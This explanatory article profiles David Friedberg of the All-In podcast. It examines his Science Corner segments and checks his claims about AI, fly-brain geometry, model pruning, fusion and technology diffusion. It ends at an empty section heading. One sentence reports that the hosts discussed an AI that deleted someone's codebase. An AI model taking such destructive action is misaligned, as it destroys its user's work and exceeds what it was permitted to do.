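# David Friedberg as the science voice of the All-In podcast, and how he frames AI

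## Who is David Friedberg, and what is his part in All-In?

David Friedberg is a South African-American entrepreneur and investor who runs the plant-breeding company Ohalo and co-hosts *All-In*, a weekly podcast about technology, business and politics. Of the four hosts, he is the one who explains science. Much of the show is now about AI, which Friedberg discusses after twenty years of building businesses from weather and plant data.

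*All-In* began in March 2020, early in the Covid pandemic, among four friends who played poker together. Friedberg's co-hosts are Jason Calacanis, the moderator and an early investor in Uber and Robinhood; Chamath Palihapitiya, a former Facebook executive who founded the investment firm Social Capital; and David Sacks, PayPal's first chief operating officer, who co-founded the venture firm Craft Ventures and became President Trump's "AI and crypto czar". By the summer of 2025, each episode drew about 750,000 downloads and YouTube views, according to the Wall Street Journal article *Silicon Valley's Favorite Podcast Is Now Hot in Washington Too* (Sayre and Simonetti, 2025). Since 2022 the hosts have also run a yearly summit, which in 2024 drew 1,950 people to Los Angeles at $7,500 a ticket. In July 2025 they co-hosted the Washington event where Trump gave a major speech on AI, so their views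 on AI reach some of the people who make policy on it.

### From weather insurance to plant genes

Friedberg earned a bachelor's degree in astrophysics from the University of California, Berkeley, in 2001. As a student, he worked part-time on mathematical modelling at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research laboratory. He then spent a few years in finance before joining Google in March 2004 as one of its first 1,000 employees. He helped run AdWords, Google's advertising system, and negotiated acquisitions.

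His first company, WeatherBill, sold weather insurance online. Friedberg has said he got the idea from a bicycle rental shop in San Francisco that he used to drive past, which had no customers when it rained. To price insurance for a shop like that, the insurer has to model how likely a given amount of rain is in a given place. Farmers also lost income to bad weather, on a much larger scale. Friedberg renamed the business The Climate Corporation in 2011 and added a service that helped farmers make decisions field by field. Monsanto, the seed and agrochemical company, bought it in 2013 for about $1.1 billion.

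In 2016, with the money and reputation from that sale, Friedberg founded The Production Board, a holding company that starts and finances businesses in food, farming and the life sciences. Alphabet, Google's parent, backed it after Friedberg held talks with Google co-founder Larry Page. In 2021 The Production Board raised $300 million from Alphabet and other investors, including BlackRock and Koch Disruptive Technologies. In November 2023 Friedberg became full-time chief executive of Ohalo, one of the companies it had incubated.

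Ohalo's main product is a method it calls Boosted Breeding. In sexual reproduction, each parent passes on half of its genes, and which half is largely chance. A breeder who crosses two good plants therefore has to sort through many offspring to find one with the right combination. Ohalo uses gene editing to interfere with that halving. The company says that the offspring then carry the complete genomes of both parents and that breeding cycles get shorter. By 2024, Ohalo had raised a little over $100 million and was working on crops including potatoes.

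Friedberg is a founder and investor, not an AI researcher. He reads research and explains it to people who don't, and his own technical experience is in statistics, insurance and crop genetics. He may well be right when he tells listeners that AI will speed up biology, and running a breeding company has surely taught him things about the subject that his co-hosts don't know. But he also has a financial interest in that forecast. His companies work with genomes, and better AI could cut the cost of finding out which genes do what, which would probably make his holdings more valuable.

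The two roles sometimes overlap on air. The May 2024 episode that covered the launch of OpenAI's GPT-4o included a chapter in which Friedberg explained his own work, described in the title as his "major breakthrough at Ohalo". The chapter ran for about 21 minutes, more than twice as long as a typical segment on somebody else's research. A less obvious overlap came in May 2026, when he interviewed Charles and Chase Koch for *All-In* about the history and management of Koch Inc., whose venture arm was among the investors in The Production Board's 2021 round.

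### The Sultan of Science

Calacanis, the moderator, usually calls on Friedberg to explain the science, often by the teasing title "Sultan of Science", which was in use by August 2024 at the latest. Summify's *David Friedberg*, an index of machine-made episode summaries, records an earlier nickname, listing him as a "queen" as early as the sixth episode and giving the full name as "Queen of Quinoa". The hosts were teasing him about his 2014 purchase of NorQuin, then the largest quinoa producer in North America.

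The hosts tease each other constantly, and Friedberg is often the target. In one 2025 episode that Sayre and Simonetti describe, Palihapitiya showed the others a note he had left in the guest book of a luxury hotel on Lake Como. It thanked the hotel, announced that the guests had taken everything, and was signed "The Friedbergs". A March 2026 episode opened with banter about Friedberg running for governor of California and ended with the news that he and Sacks were joining PCAST, the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The segment has also been parodied, or at least borrowed, in a spring 2024 episode that has a "Crypto Corner with Chamath".

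Outside science, Friedberg's most persistent theme is probably government debt. In one episode, according to Summify, he argued for austerity because US debt had grown dangerously large relative to the economy. Sacks agreed that spending mattered but considered peace equally important, while Palihapitiya put energy independence first. Friedberg also regularly criticizes socialism, which was often in the news in the summer of 2026. All-In's episode summaries for 15 and 21 August list the rise of socialism as a reaction to capitalism, corporate America's part in democratic socialism, and government spending.

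He also interviews guests on his own. In spring 2026 these included executives from the defence companies Palantir and Anduril, and the longevity entrepreneur Bryan Johnson, who had taken a powerful psychedelic and discussed his brain scans. In late August he interviewed Eric Weinstein about heterodox thinking in science. In the same hour, Friedberg may tell listeners about a new cancer study and argue for his views on taxes, spending and the size of government.

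### What the press has made of him

Journalists have mostly written about the four hosts as a group. Sayre and Simonetti present the show as a sign of how close the technology industry and Trump's political movement have become. They introduce Friedberg as a former Google executive, and then as an investor who sold a company to Monsanto and now heads Ohalo. They don't mention his role as the show's science explainer. They quote him only once, calling a visit to the White House to interview the Treasury secretary "one of the best days of my life."

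Other coverage has had a similar focus. In January 2023 Slate argued that the hosts, despite their insider knowledge, tended to fall back on familiar conservative talking points. The hosts responded on air, spending more than ten minutes on the article at the start of *Microsoft to invest $10B in OpenAI, generative AI hype*. In September 2025 Vanity Fair focused on the summit and the hosts' shift from criticising Trump to supporting him. One exception is Geoff Koch's June 2023 profile of Friedberg himself in *California*, the magazine of Berkeley's alumni association.

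Part of the reason is that the hosts rarely cooperate with reporters. Jon Steinberg, an editor at the technology news site The Information, asked Calacanis for an interview in August 2022 and was told they would "let the pod speak for itself". A week later the hosts told listeners that such requests were probably for hit pieces. More than a year later, a colleague of Steinberg's tried again and sent criticisms for comment, and Calacanis and Palihapitiya replied with poop emojis. The hosts also declined to talk to The Wall Street Journal. The episodes are therefore the main source on how Friedberg explains science and AI.

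### How often the science corner appears

The science corner is a short segment in which Friedberg explains a recent paper, discovery or natural event to the other three hosts. By spring 2024 the show's producers were using "Science Corner" as a regular label in the chapter lists they publish with each episode, so the segments can be counted.

Two runs of consecutive weekly episodes give a rough idea of how often All-In covers science. Four of the sixteen episodes have a chapter labelled Science Corner, and another four have a chapter on a scientific subject without that label. The first run is six episodes from All-In's show notes for spring 2024, ending in early June. The second is ten episodes from 27 March to 29 May 2026, excluding stand-alone interviews, taken from All-In's chapter lists and a longer copy of them.

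| Episode | Subject | Labelled Science Corner | Involves AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024, with Sheryl Sandberg | OpenCRISPR-1, a gene editor designed with AI | Yes | Yes |
| May 2024, with Sam Altman | AlphaFold 3, Google's model of protein structure | No | Yes |
| May 2024, GPT-4o launch | Ohalo's breeding method | No | No |
| May 2024, Scarlett Johansson and OpenAI | Plastics found in testicles | No | No |
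| June 2024 | Ocean temperatures and the hurricane season | Yes | No |
| 24 April 2026 | A possible cause of colon cancer in young people | Yes | No |
| 1 May 2026 | Retatrutide, a weight-loss drug, and other peptides | No | No |
| 15 May 2026 | The effects of a strong El Niño | Yes | No |

(A chapter from 3 April 2026 on whether quantum computers could break Bitcoin might make a ninth, though it reads more like a crypto item.)

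Sixteen episodes is a small sample, and a rate of one in four could easily be one in seven or one in three over a longer stretch. But the sample is enough to show that the science corner is an occasional feature. The segments are also short. The one on El Niño lasted about nine minutes of a 76-minute episode, and the one on colon cancer lasted about eleven minutes. The science corner tends to come last or next to last, after markets and politics.

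The subjects are mostly medicine, genetics and climate. Two of the eight involve AI, both times as a tool for biology. An AI model helped design the protein in OpenCRISPR-1, a gene-editing system, and AlphaFold 3 predicts the shapes that proteins and other molecules take when they bind together. An AI company or product appears in the chapter titles of all ten of the 2026 episodes, nearly always under business or politics. Most of what listeners hear about AI on *All-In* therefore comes from the general argument among the four hosts, where Friedberg has no special standing, rather than from the science corner, where he chooses the subject and sets the terms.

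The segment got its own episode on 30 September 2025, when *All-In* released the Science Corner Special. It paired Friedberg with Cleo Abram, who makes *Huge If True*, an optimistic YouTube series about technology. The astrophysicist Alex Filippenko spoke about the James Webb Space Telescope, then took questions on black holes, why no one has found alien life, and cuts to research grants. Keller Rinaudo Cliffton, the chief executive of the drone-delivery company Zipline, came last and talked about instant delivery and what it could do for healthcare. No chapter of the special is about AI. Friedberg likes to tell science stories about machines that let people do something they could not do before, and the telescope and the delivery drone fit that description, as the gene editors do.

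The 2026 segments have covered a wider range of topics. In late February, All-In ran a science corner on Yamanaka factors, four proteins that can push an adult cell back towards a younger, more flexible state. According to Synopstream, another service that summarises episodes by machine, Friedberg explained how researchers hope to use them to reverse ageing in cells and restore sight, with trials in people. The segment lasted about six minutes and ran between reactions to the State of the Union address and a Supreme Court ruling on tariffs.

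His segment on 31 July was about hyperbolic geometry in neural networks, according to StationLM's *Chip Stocks Crash, $20B Fund Margin Called, Frontier Labs* (2026). Hyperbolic space expands faster and faster with distance from any starting point, which leaves a lot of room for branching structures like family trees. Of the six labelled segments described here, this is the only one about how AI systems work. The OpenCRISPR-1 segment, two years earlier, was about what a biologist could do with an AI system.

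## How does a science corner turn a paper into a lesson about AI?

In the science corner of 31 July 2026, Friedberg started with a single paper and ended with a view on AI. *Network geometry of the Drosophila brain* (Sulyok, Balogh and Palla, 2026) maps how the neurons in a fruit fly's brain connect to one another. Friedberg described the data and the main result correctly, but he misread one important number, and his later remarks about consciousness aren't in the paper.

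### From a fly's brain to the AI labs

Calacanis called on Friedberg at the end of the episode. Earlier, the hosts had argued about Pacing the Frontier, an open letter in which staff of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development.

Friedberg began with data from scientists who traced the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain. The brain has 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. He told listeners that the wiring fits a curved, "hyperbolic" space better than the ordinary space the brain sits in, and he used everyday images to explain the geometry. Then he linked this geometry to consciousness.

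Calacanis asked whether the AI labs were rebuilding brains. Friedberg answered that biology far exceeds today's silicon models. He also said the question was a bigger topic for people who had thought about it longer.

### What the researchers did

A wiring diagram lists which neurons connect to which. Embedding it in a space means giving every neuron a position so that connected neurons are close together and unconnected ones are far apart, which is easier in some spaces than in others.

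A circle of radius r has a circumference of 2πr on a flat sheet and 2π sinh(r), which grows exponentially, in a hyperbolic plane with the standard curvature. At a radius of 10 units, the flat circle is about 63 units around and the hyperbolic one about 69,000. A family tree in which every branch splits in two needs that room because it has 1,024 branches after ten splits and more than a million after twenty.

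For the hyperbolic map, Sulyok and colleagues used an algorithm called CLOVE, which works only in two dimensions. It finds groups of densely connected neurons and arranges them around a circle, with closely linked groups next to each other. It then repeats this inside each group, down to single neurons. Neurons with many connections go near the centre and those with few go near the edge.

To map the network in ordinary space, the researchers used Node2vec, which takes many random walks through the network and puts neurons close together if they often appear near each other on a walk. Node2vec works in any number of dimensions, and the researchers tried 2 to 512. Each dimension is a coordinate, so a 64-dimensional map gives each neuron's position as 64 numbers.

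The paper's network was smaller than the one Friedberg described, with 132,483 neurons and about 2.5 million connections, partly because it counts multiple synapses between the same two neurons as one connection and leaves out neurons with no path to the main network.

They scored each map on eight measures, three of which appear below:

- **Link prediction** is the chance that a randomly chosen connected pair of neurons is closer together on the map than a randomly chosen unconnected pair. Guessing would score 0.5.
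- **Routing success** tests whether the map is any use for finding a way through the network. A message starts at one neuron and always moves to whichever neighbour is closest to its target. The score is the share of messages that arrive, since some end up going round in circles.
- **Distance match** is the rank correlation between distance on the map and the number of steps between two neurons in the network. A perfect match would score 1.

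| Map | Link prediction | Routing success | Distance match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real positions in the brain, 3 dimensions | 0.862 | 0.075 | 0.363 |
| Hyperbolic space, 2 dimensions | 0.960 | 0.553 | 0.528 |
| Ordinary space, 3 dimensions | 0.920 | 0.061 | 0.476 |
| Ordinary space, 8 dimensions | 0.986 | 0.438 | 0.613 |
| Ordinary space, 16 dimensions | 0.993 | 0.629 | 0.653 |
| Ordinary space, 32 dimensions | 0.995 | 0.767 | 0.660 |
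| Ordinary space, 64 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.847 | 0.642 |
| Ordinary space, 128 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.859 | 0.554 |
| Ordinary space, 512 dimensions | 0.987 | 0.493 | 0.165 |

The flat hyperbolic map beats the neurons' real positions on all eight measures. The gap is largest for routing, where 55% of messages arrive using the map and less than 8% arrive using the real positions. Friedberg's broad account of the result is therefore right, and the result was surprising and worth telling people about.

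### Where the 64 dimensions come from

Friedberg treated 64 as the number of ordinary dimensions needed to match the hyperbolic map, and concluded that the brain "has to take 64 dimensions". But ordinary space catches up much sooner, leading on four of the eight measures at 8 dimensions and on six at 16. One sentence in the paper's abstract gives roughly 16 dimensions as the point where ordinary space overtakes the hyperbolic map and roughly 64 as the point where ordinary space does best. Friedberg seems to have confused the two.

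The peak at 64 dimensions is approximate, since the distance match is best at 32 and routing success at 128. Sulyok and colleagues suggest 64 or 128 as a reasonable compromise for anyone using Node2vec on this network. This is advice about using the software and doesn't imply that the brain needs a particular number of dimensions. Two hyperbolic dimensions already do very well, and no ordinary map beats them on one measure, the share of real connections among the closest 5% of pairs.

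The comparison between the two spaces also has limits. Sulyok and colleagues warn that maps with more dimensions have a built-in advantage, because there are more ways to arrange the points. CLOVE and Node2vec also differ in both the space they use and how they place neurons, so some of the gap between them may come from the algorithms. A cleaner test would run one method in both kinds of space.

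### What the paper can tell us about consciousness

The paper discusses how the fly's brain is organised and concludes that hyperbolic space is a natural fit for wiring made of groups within groups. It draws no conclusion about consciousness. The data come from electron microscope images of one female fly's brain, which show where the connections are, but not which neurons were firing or what the fly was experiencing, if anything.

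Hyperbolic maps also work well for many other networks with a few heavily connected hubs. Researchers have made them for the internet, and hardly anyone takes that as evidence that the internet is conscious. So if the geometry is related to consciousness, it can't be enough on its own.

Friedberg's underlying suspicion that brains may have something computers lack is a respectable position. Neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory holds that consciousness depends on a system's physical cause-and-effect structure, and that an ordinary digital computer would have very little consciousness however clever its software. Many researchers reject the theory, but it at least offers a reason why the hardware should matter, unlike a map of a fly's wiring.

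The number of dimensions is an especially weak way to distinguish brains from computers. Sulyok and colleagues made their 64-dimensional map on a computer, and if 64 dimensions were enough for consciousness, computers would have been conscious years ago. Language models use far more dimensions. LLaMA-2-7B, a fairly small model that Meta released in 2023, represents each fragment of text as a list of 4,096 numbers.

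### Is biology really so far ahead?

Friedberg is clearly right if you measure how much a brain does with very little hardware and energy, though other measures could give a different answer. Flies find their way over long distances, form long-term memories and interact socially with a brain smaller than a poppy seed. LLaMA-2-7B couldn't control a landing on a ceiling, even though it has about 140 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as the fly has synapses.

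But language models can write software and summarise contracts, which a fly can't do. Comparing a fly's synapse count with a model's parameter count doesn't show which is more capable either, because a synapse is a living structure that does more than a parameter, which is a single stored number. "Biology far exceeds silicon" is true of only some abilities, and flies lack most of the abilities that matter for the AI debate.

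The step from consciousness to AI is weaker still. If Friedberg is right that no silicon system will ever be conscious, that would matter a great deal for whether people owe AI systems moral consideration, but it would have little bearing on what the systems can do or how dangerous they are. In the 1 May 2026 episode, for example, the hosts discussed an AI that had deleted someone's codebase, and the loss was the same whether or not the AI felt anything.

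The idea that today's models fall far short of brains shouldn't have reassured listeners, but it may have reassured some of them, because they had heard an argument about slowing AI down earlier in the episode. In Friedberg's defence, he was answering Calacanis's question on the spot, and he did say that others had thought about it for longer. He was much less careful about the 64 dimensions, a mistake he could have corrected by checking the paper.

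### A second case: shrinking neural networks

All-In's chapter lists for early 2026 include no other science corner on AI, so the closest comparison is a paper that Friedberg used in the 1 May episode, apparently during the opening discussion of OpenAI's missed targets. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018) studies pruning, which means deleting the parameters that a trained network can do without. Listeners heard that pruning can remove about 90% of a network and make it cheaper to run.

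The abstract does open with that claim, including the part about keeping the network's accuracy, but the claim summarizes earlier research. Frankle and Carbin asked why, if a network still works at a tenth of its size, researchers couldn't train the small version from the start and save most of the computation needed for training too. Researchers had tried this, but the small networks learned more slowly and ended up less accurate.

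Frankle and Carbin's method had four steps:

1. Give a full-sized network random starting values.
2. Train it.
3. Delete the parameters with the smallest values.
4. Set the remaining ones back to the values they had before training, and train this smaller network by itself.

The small networks now learned as well as the full ones, often at 10–20% of the original size or less. In one test, a network with 21% of its parameters left reached its best point 38% sooner than the full network. When the researchers gave the small networks new random starting values, the advantage disappeared. They concluded that a large network contains a few small ones that happen to start with good values, like winning lottery tickets. But finding a winning ticket required training the full network first, usually several times, so the method alone didn't reduce the computation needed for training.

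Their networks recognised handwritten digits and small photographs, and the largest had about 20 million parameters. LLaMA-2-7B has 350 times as many. More recent papers are a better guide to what pruning does to a language model.

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, pruned LLaMA-2-7B and several other models. They measured the damage by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between when it predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. The full LLaMA-2-7B scored 5.47. When SparseGPT, a widely used quick method, removed 90% of the parameters, the score rose to 1,514, which makes the model useless. Jang and colleagues instead removed the parameters gradually and kept training the model as they went. Their version scored 11.60, still about twice the original. A larger model with 32 billion parameters did only slightly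 better, going from 5.12 to 10.08.

Pruning also saves less than the share of parameters removed would suggest. According to *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026), a tenfold gain in speed or memory requires removing at least 90% of a model, and most pruning methods break down at that level. Jang and colleagues removed 95% of LLaMA-2-7B, and the pruned model generated text 3.23 times as fast, using about a sixth of the memory. The speed gain is limited because chips work best on solid blocks of numbers, and pruning leaves scattered gaps. Storing the positions of the remaining numbers also takes memory.

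As with the fly's brain, the number appears in the paper's abstract, and the problem is applying it to something the researchers didn't test. Frankle and Carbin didn't test language models, and Sulyok and colleagues didn't test anything related to consciousness. Two cases are too few to show how often Friedberg does this.

Newer research on pruning, though, gives Friedberg more support. *The Unseen Frontier* (2025) describes a "sparsity wall" at 50–60%, beyond which language models used to get much worse, and reports pruning models of up to 13 billion parameters by almost 90% "without significant performance degradation". That description seems generous, since Jang and colleagues' newer method still doubles perplexity at 90%. But language models can clearly be pruned much further than before, and the evidence that AI models will get smaller and cheaper to run is now better than what the 2018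 paper could provide.

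## Why does he describe AI as a tool for science and production?

Friedberg welcomes smaller, cheaper models because he expects almost everyone to eventually use AI to make things. He explained why on *Modern Wisdom*, Chris Williamson's interview podcast, in an episode that The Singju Post (2026) transcribed in April. He sees AI as a tool that, like electricity, is useful in many fields, and as the newest in a long line of tools that turn data into predictions.

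Friedberg's argument starts with people gathering data about the physical world and using it to predict what a new molecule or machine would do. If the prediction is good enough, they can build one that works, and he mentions cancer drugs and moon rockets as examples. He also thinks these advances compound, because cheap energy, automated labour and longer lives each make the others more useful. He says a new technology makes a few owners rich at first, but then gets cheaper and spreads to nearly everyone, which he calls diffusion.

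He thinks people fear AI for the same reason they feared many earlier disasters that never came. He gives the example of Europeans in the late 19th century, who worried about running out of the bird droppings they shipped from islands off South America to use as fertiliser. Then chemists developed the Haber-Bosch process, which makes fertiliser from nitrogen in the air, and the population soared. But the alarm helped bring about the solution, because when the chemist William Crookes warned of famine in 1898, he also told his colleagues to find a way to use the nitrogen in the air. The process also supplied Germany with explosives in the First World War, so it's an odd example of a powerful tool that is nothing to fear.

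### Proteins and crops

The best example of Friedberg's argument is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Working out a single shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In October 2024, DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker of the University of Washington. Friedberg explained the award in the All-In episode *Hurricane fallout, AlphaFold, Google breakup, Jayter's Ball, VC giveback, TikTok survey*, almost four years after he first explained AlphaFold on the show.

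He compared the chain to a beaded necklace that collapses on itself. He said that if scientists can predict the shape from the sequence of beads, they can write a sequence for a protein that does a particular job, such as attacking a cancer or breaking down plastic. This treats two separate problems as one. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, while Baker won his half of the prize for designing new proteins. Friedberg did credit Baker, and he cautioned that it would be a couple of years before the work transformed the world.

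AlphaFold also benefited from data that many sciences lack. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over five decades and put in a public database.

Plant breeders have no equivalent, though they do have plenty of DNA. A genome language model learns from DNA much as a chatbot learns from text, by predicting the next letter or a missing one, and in doing so learns which sequences living things tend to keep. A breeder can use the model to rank thousands of possible genetic changes, make the most promising ones with the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and grow only those. But breeders have far fewer records of how a particular genome yields in a particular field, and each new record takes a growing season to collect.

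Friedberg discussed these models in *David Friedberg on AI-First Startups & the Future of Biology* (2025), an episode of Calacanis's other podcast, This Week in Startups. The episode was made with Google Cloud, which sells AI services. One chapter title describes the genome model as a "GPT for DNA" that is already in production. According to a machine-made summary, Friedberg also recommended using AI for hiring and for checking companies before buying them, and discussed the need for quality control because models produce false information.

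Boosted Breeding, Ohalo's best-known product, is a gene-editing method, so it relies less on AI than this might suggest. When Friedberg described the company to Williamson in April, he talked about chromosomes and seed potatoes for several minutes and didn't mention AI.

A medical study from 2026 supports him better. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study in *Science* in which an AI system and general physicians diagnosed simulated patients by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases, the AI was right 83% of the time, while physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. Real patients are messier than simulated ones, but these gaps are very large.

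### Fusion and the price of electricity

Friedberg hopes AI will help make energy almost free through nuclear fusion. A fusion reactor heats hydrogen to around 100 million degrees and uses magnets to hold the resulting plasma in place. The plasma's own magnetic field pushes back and makes it unstable, so the magnets need constant adjustment. Friedberg told Williamson that AI seemed to be solving this control problem, and that reactor runs in China had lengthened from 17 seconds to 30 minutes in about three years.

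The published records are less dramatic. China's EAST reactor held a plasma for 403 seconds in April 2023 and for 1,066 seconds in January 2025. France's WEST reactor reached 1,337 seconds, about 22 minutes, a month later. AI has also controlled plasma in a reactor, but the best-known demonstration was on a Swiss machine whose runs last a few seconds at most. DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center reported in 2022 that they had trained an AI system to steer its magnets. There is little public evidence that AI made the long runs possible.

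Friedberg was also wrong to say that nothing in a fusion plant is radioactive. Most designs use tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, and the reaction makes parts of the reactor radioactive. His claim that a swimming pool of seawater could supply the world's electricity for a year is true of an Olympic pool if the reactor can fuse all the ordinary hydrogen in the water, as the sun does. Planned reactors need deuterium, which makes up about one in 6,400 of the hydrogen atoms in seawater. They would need about 4,000 pools, which is still very little water for that much electricity.

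On 31 July 2026, Palihapitiya raised a commercial objection on *All-In*. Nobody cares where their electrons come from, he said, and solar will win on price. Friedberg replied that one fusion reactor could yield up to a million times as much as a large solar field. But he also put a reactor's output at hundreds of megawatts to gigawatts, and the two claims don't fit together:

| Source | Average output, in megawatts |
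|---|---|
| Solar panels on one house | 0.001 |
| Large solar field (1 gigawatt in full sun) | 250 |
| One 1-gigawatt reactor, running 90% of the time | 900 |
| All human energy use | about 20,000,000 |
| A million large solar fields | 250,000,000 |

The reactor produces less than four times as much as the solar field, but about a million times as much as one roof. Friedberg may have been thinking of fuel, since a kilogram of fusion fuel releases roughly ten million times as much energy as a kilogram of coal.

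Neither comparison addresses Palihapitiya's point about price. Friedberg's own argument also depends on price. He told Williamson that electricity at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, compared with the 15 to 40 cents Americans pay now, would expand every economy. Nobody knows whether fusion can reach that price, because no fusion plant has sold electricity. Friedberg also acknowledged that the long runs still used more energy than they produced. A better reply would have been that a reactor works at night and in winter, when a solar field needs expensive storage or backup.

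### Does technology always spread?

When Williamson worried that AI would concentrate power in a few hands, Friedberg pointed to Cisco, which makes equipment that directs internet traffic. People once thought its owners would run the world, he said, but every technology eventually becomes a commodity.

He is right about Cisco, which was briefly the world's most valuable company in March 2000 and then lost more than 80% of its value. But he picked a part of the internet business that became a commodity, unlike search, where a US judge ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly. On All-In that October, Friedberg argued against breaking up companies just for being big, because their spare cash pays for research. He doubted that start-ups funded by $10 million cheques would have built AlphaFold and given away 200 million protein structures. Sacks thought Google should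 probably be split into three companies.

That's a reasonable defence of Google, but it fits badly with the argument from Cisco. Concentrated profits can pay for something like AlphaFold only if they last for years, and diffusion is supposed to reduce them. Friedberg also cited Bell Labs, which invented the transistor as the research arm of the telephone monopoly AT&T. The transistor spread partly because a 1956 antitrust settlement made AT&T license its existing patents for free.

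His medical example is CAR-T therapy, in which doctors take immune cells out of a patient, reprogram them to attack a cancer and put them back. Friedberg said the price had started in the millions, was falling to $500,000 and would eventually reach $5,000. In fact, the first CAR-T therapy, Kymriah, went on sale in the United States in 2017 at $475,000, and its American price has since gone up. The treatment is getting cheaper mainly because India approved its own version in 2023, which costs about a tenth as much.

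The evidence for AI itself is much stronger. Friedberg told Williamson that start-ups were cutting the cost of a token, the small piece of text that a model reads or writes, by a factor of a thousand, though he didn't say over what period. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold fall would take a little under three years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a slower rate of five to ten times a year, so the same fall would take three to four years.

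Some costs have fallen much faster than average. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that costs fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score, but doubted that the fastest declines would last. In the September report, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold in under 18 months, from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents. Friedberg's figure is therefore possible, but it describes an unusually good case.

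He also told Williamson that people no longer depend on data centres, because they can run good open-weight models at home. His example was an experiment by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI. In Friedberg's version, about 30 AI agents talked to one another on a home computer over a weekend and built a model better than the one ChatGPT had used not long before.

Most of the details are wrong. Kahn's *The Karpathy Loop* (2026) describes a single agent that ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that sped up the training of a small language model. Karpathy then applied the changes to a somewhat larger model, which trained 11% faster. He planned to have many agents work together in the next version. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the 11% improvement cut the time needed to match GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours.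 That test ran on eight Nvidia H100s, according to Analytics Vidhya's *Karpathy’s Autoresearch*. These data-centre chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each.

Karpathy expected all the frontier labs to adopt the experiment's method, with swarms of agents tuning small models, the best ideas moving up to larger ones, and people helping only a little, if at all. The labs with the most computing power would then gain the most, which is nearly the opposite of what Friedberg concluded from the experiment.

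He is still broadly right about home computers. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics chip trailed the frontier by a year or less. Last year's best model is probably good enough for a small business that wants help with its contracts. A year matters much more to someone racing to patent a drug, and the spread of open models does little to stop the frontier labs from winning such races.

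### Growing out of the debt

Friedberg also has an economic reason to want AI to succeed. He has long warned about US government debt, and he sees AI as a way out of it. If AI lets each worker produce more, the economy grows, tax receipts rise and the debt shrinks relative to both. Farming shows how much productivity can rise. About 40% of American workers farmed in 1900 (Friedberg says 80%), and less than 2% do today.

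The US government owes the public roughly as much as the country produces in a year, and it borrows about another 6% of that each year. Just to keep pace with the debt, the economy has to grow by about 6% a year in dollars. With inflation at 2%, that means real growth of about 4%, roughly twice what government forecasters usually assume.

Two of Friedberg's other hopes would make this harder. He expects AI and robots to make goods very cheap, but the debt is a fixed number of dollars, so falling prices make it harder to pay off. He also expects people to work far less, but most federal revenue comes from taxes on income and wages. Congress could tax profits or wealth more heavily instead, but Friedberg told Williamson that a wealth tax would end private property rights.

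So far, most companies haven't seen much of the gain. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported any effect from AI on their operating profit, and the share was no longer rising. Profit is an imperfect measure, since competition can lead companies to pass the savings on to customers. Factories also took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners first had to rearrange the work around them. A similar delay with AI wouldn't prove Friedberg wrong about the technology, but the interest on the debt would keep growing in the meantime.

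Cheap models also complicate this argument. In April, Friedberg offered their spread as a reason not to fear a monopoly, but in July he saw cheap Chinese models as a threat to the American gains he was counting on. Both effects come from the same price competition. An Ohio machine shop that uses a free Chinese model still becomes more productive, and American output still rises. American AI companies and their shareholders lose money, and the government loses the tax those companies would have paid. If AI is valuable mainly as a tool, as Friedberg usually says, it should matter much less who sells it.

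### A difference in kind

Williamson's main objection was that AI might differ in kind from earlier technologies, and that nobody can assume displaced workers will find new jobs as before. Friedberg answered that the car put stable hands out of work but also led to mechanics, petrol stations, motels and whole towns along the highways, which nobody had foreseen.

That comparison works if workers today are like the stable hands. The economist Wassily Leontief thought they might be more like the horses, which didn't find new jobs when engines took over their work. Motels needed people to do work that cars couldn't, such as making beds. If AI and robots can do both the old jobs and the new ones, new industries may not need many people.

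Friedberg's answer is that people will own the robots. He imagines someone telling a robot in the garage to make custom bicycles. The robot orders the parts, builds the bikes and ships them, and the owner sells them online without knowing how to make one. But if everyone has such a robot, the neighbours can make bicycles too, and competition pushes the price down towards the cost of the parts. Customers get much cheaper bicycles, but the owner may earn almost nothing. The money would go to whoever owns things that robots can't copy, such as land. When Friedberg and Williamson joked about robots building anyone a Hogwarts for next to nothing, Williamson noted that the buyer would still have to get the land.

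Williamson also pointed out that a man who shovelled manure in Manhattan could follow a friend into a new trade, whereas in Friedberg's future he would have to start a business. Some people won't manage that. Friedberg replied that everyone is born with agency, and that schools, employers and governments have trained people out of it. As evidence, he cited Americans who make a living on Etsy, Instagram and TikTok, which few would have believed possible 15 years earlier.

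These people show that more of the public can run a business than expected, but they chose to try and succeeded, so their results are weak evidence about everyone else. Williamson then wondered whether relying on AI might weaken people's agency, and the conversation moved on to factories on the moon.

Later in the interview, Friedberg said that he wanted AI to be "a rocket boost for me and everyone else", which suggests a tool that people steer. But he had also talked about an AI that anticipates everything a person will do next, and about "a species that might be more intelligent than humanity in aggregate". If he means that literally, he has conceded much of Williamson's point, because no earlier tool could make its own plans.

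## What does he say about AI's dangers, and where do his co-hosts differ?

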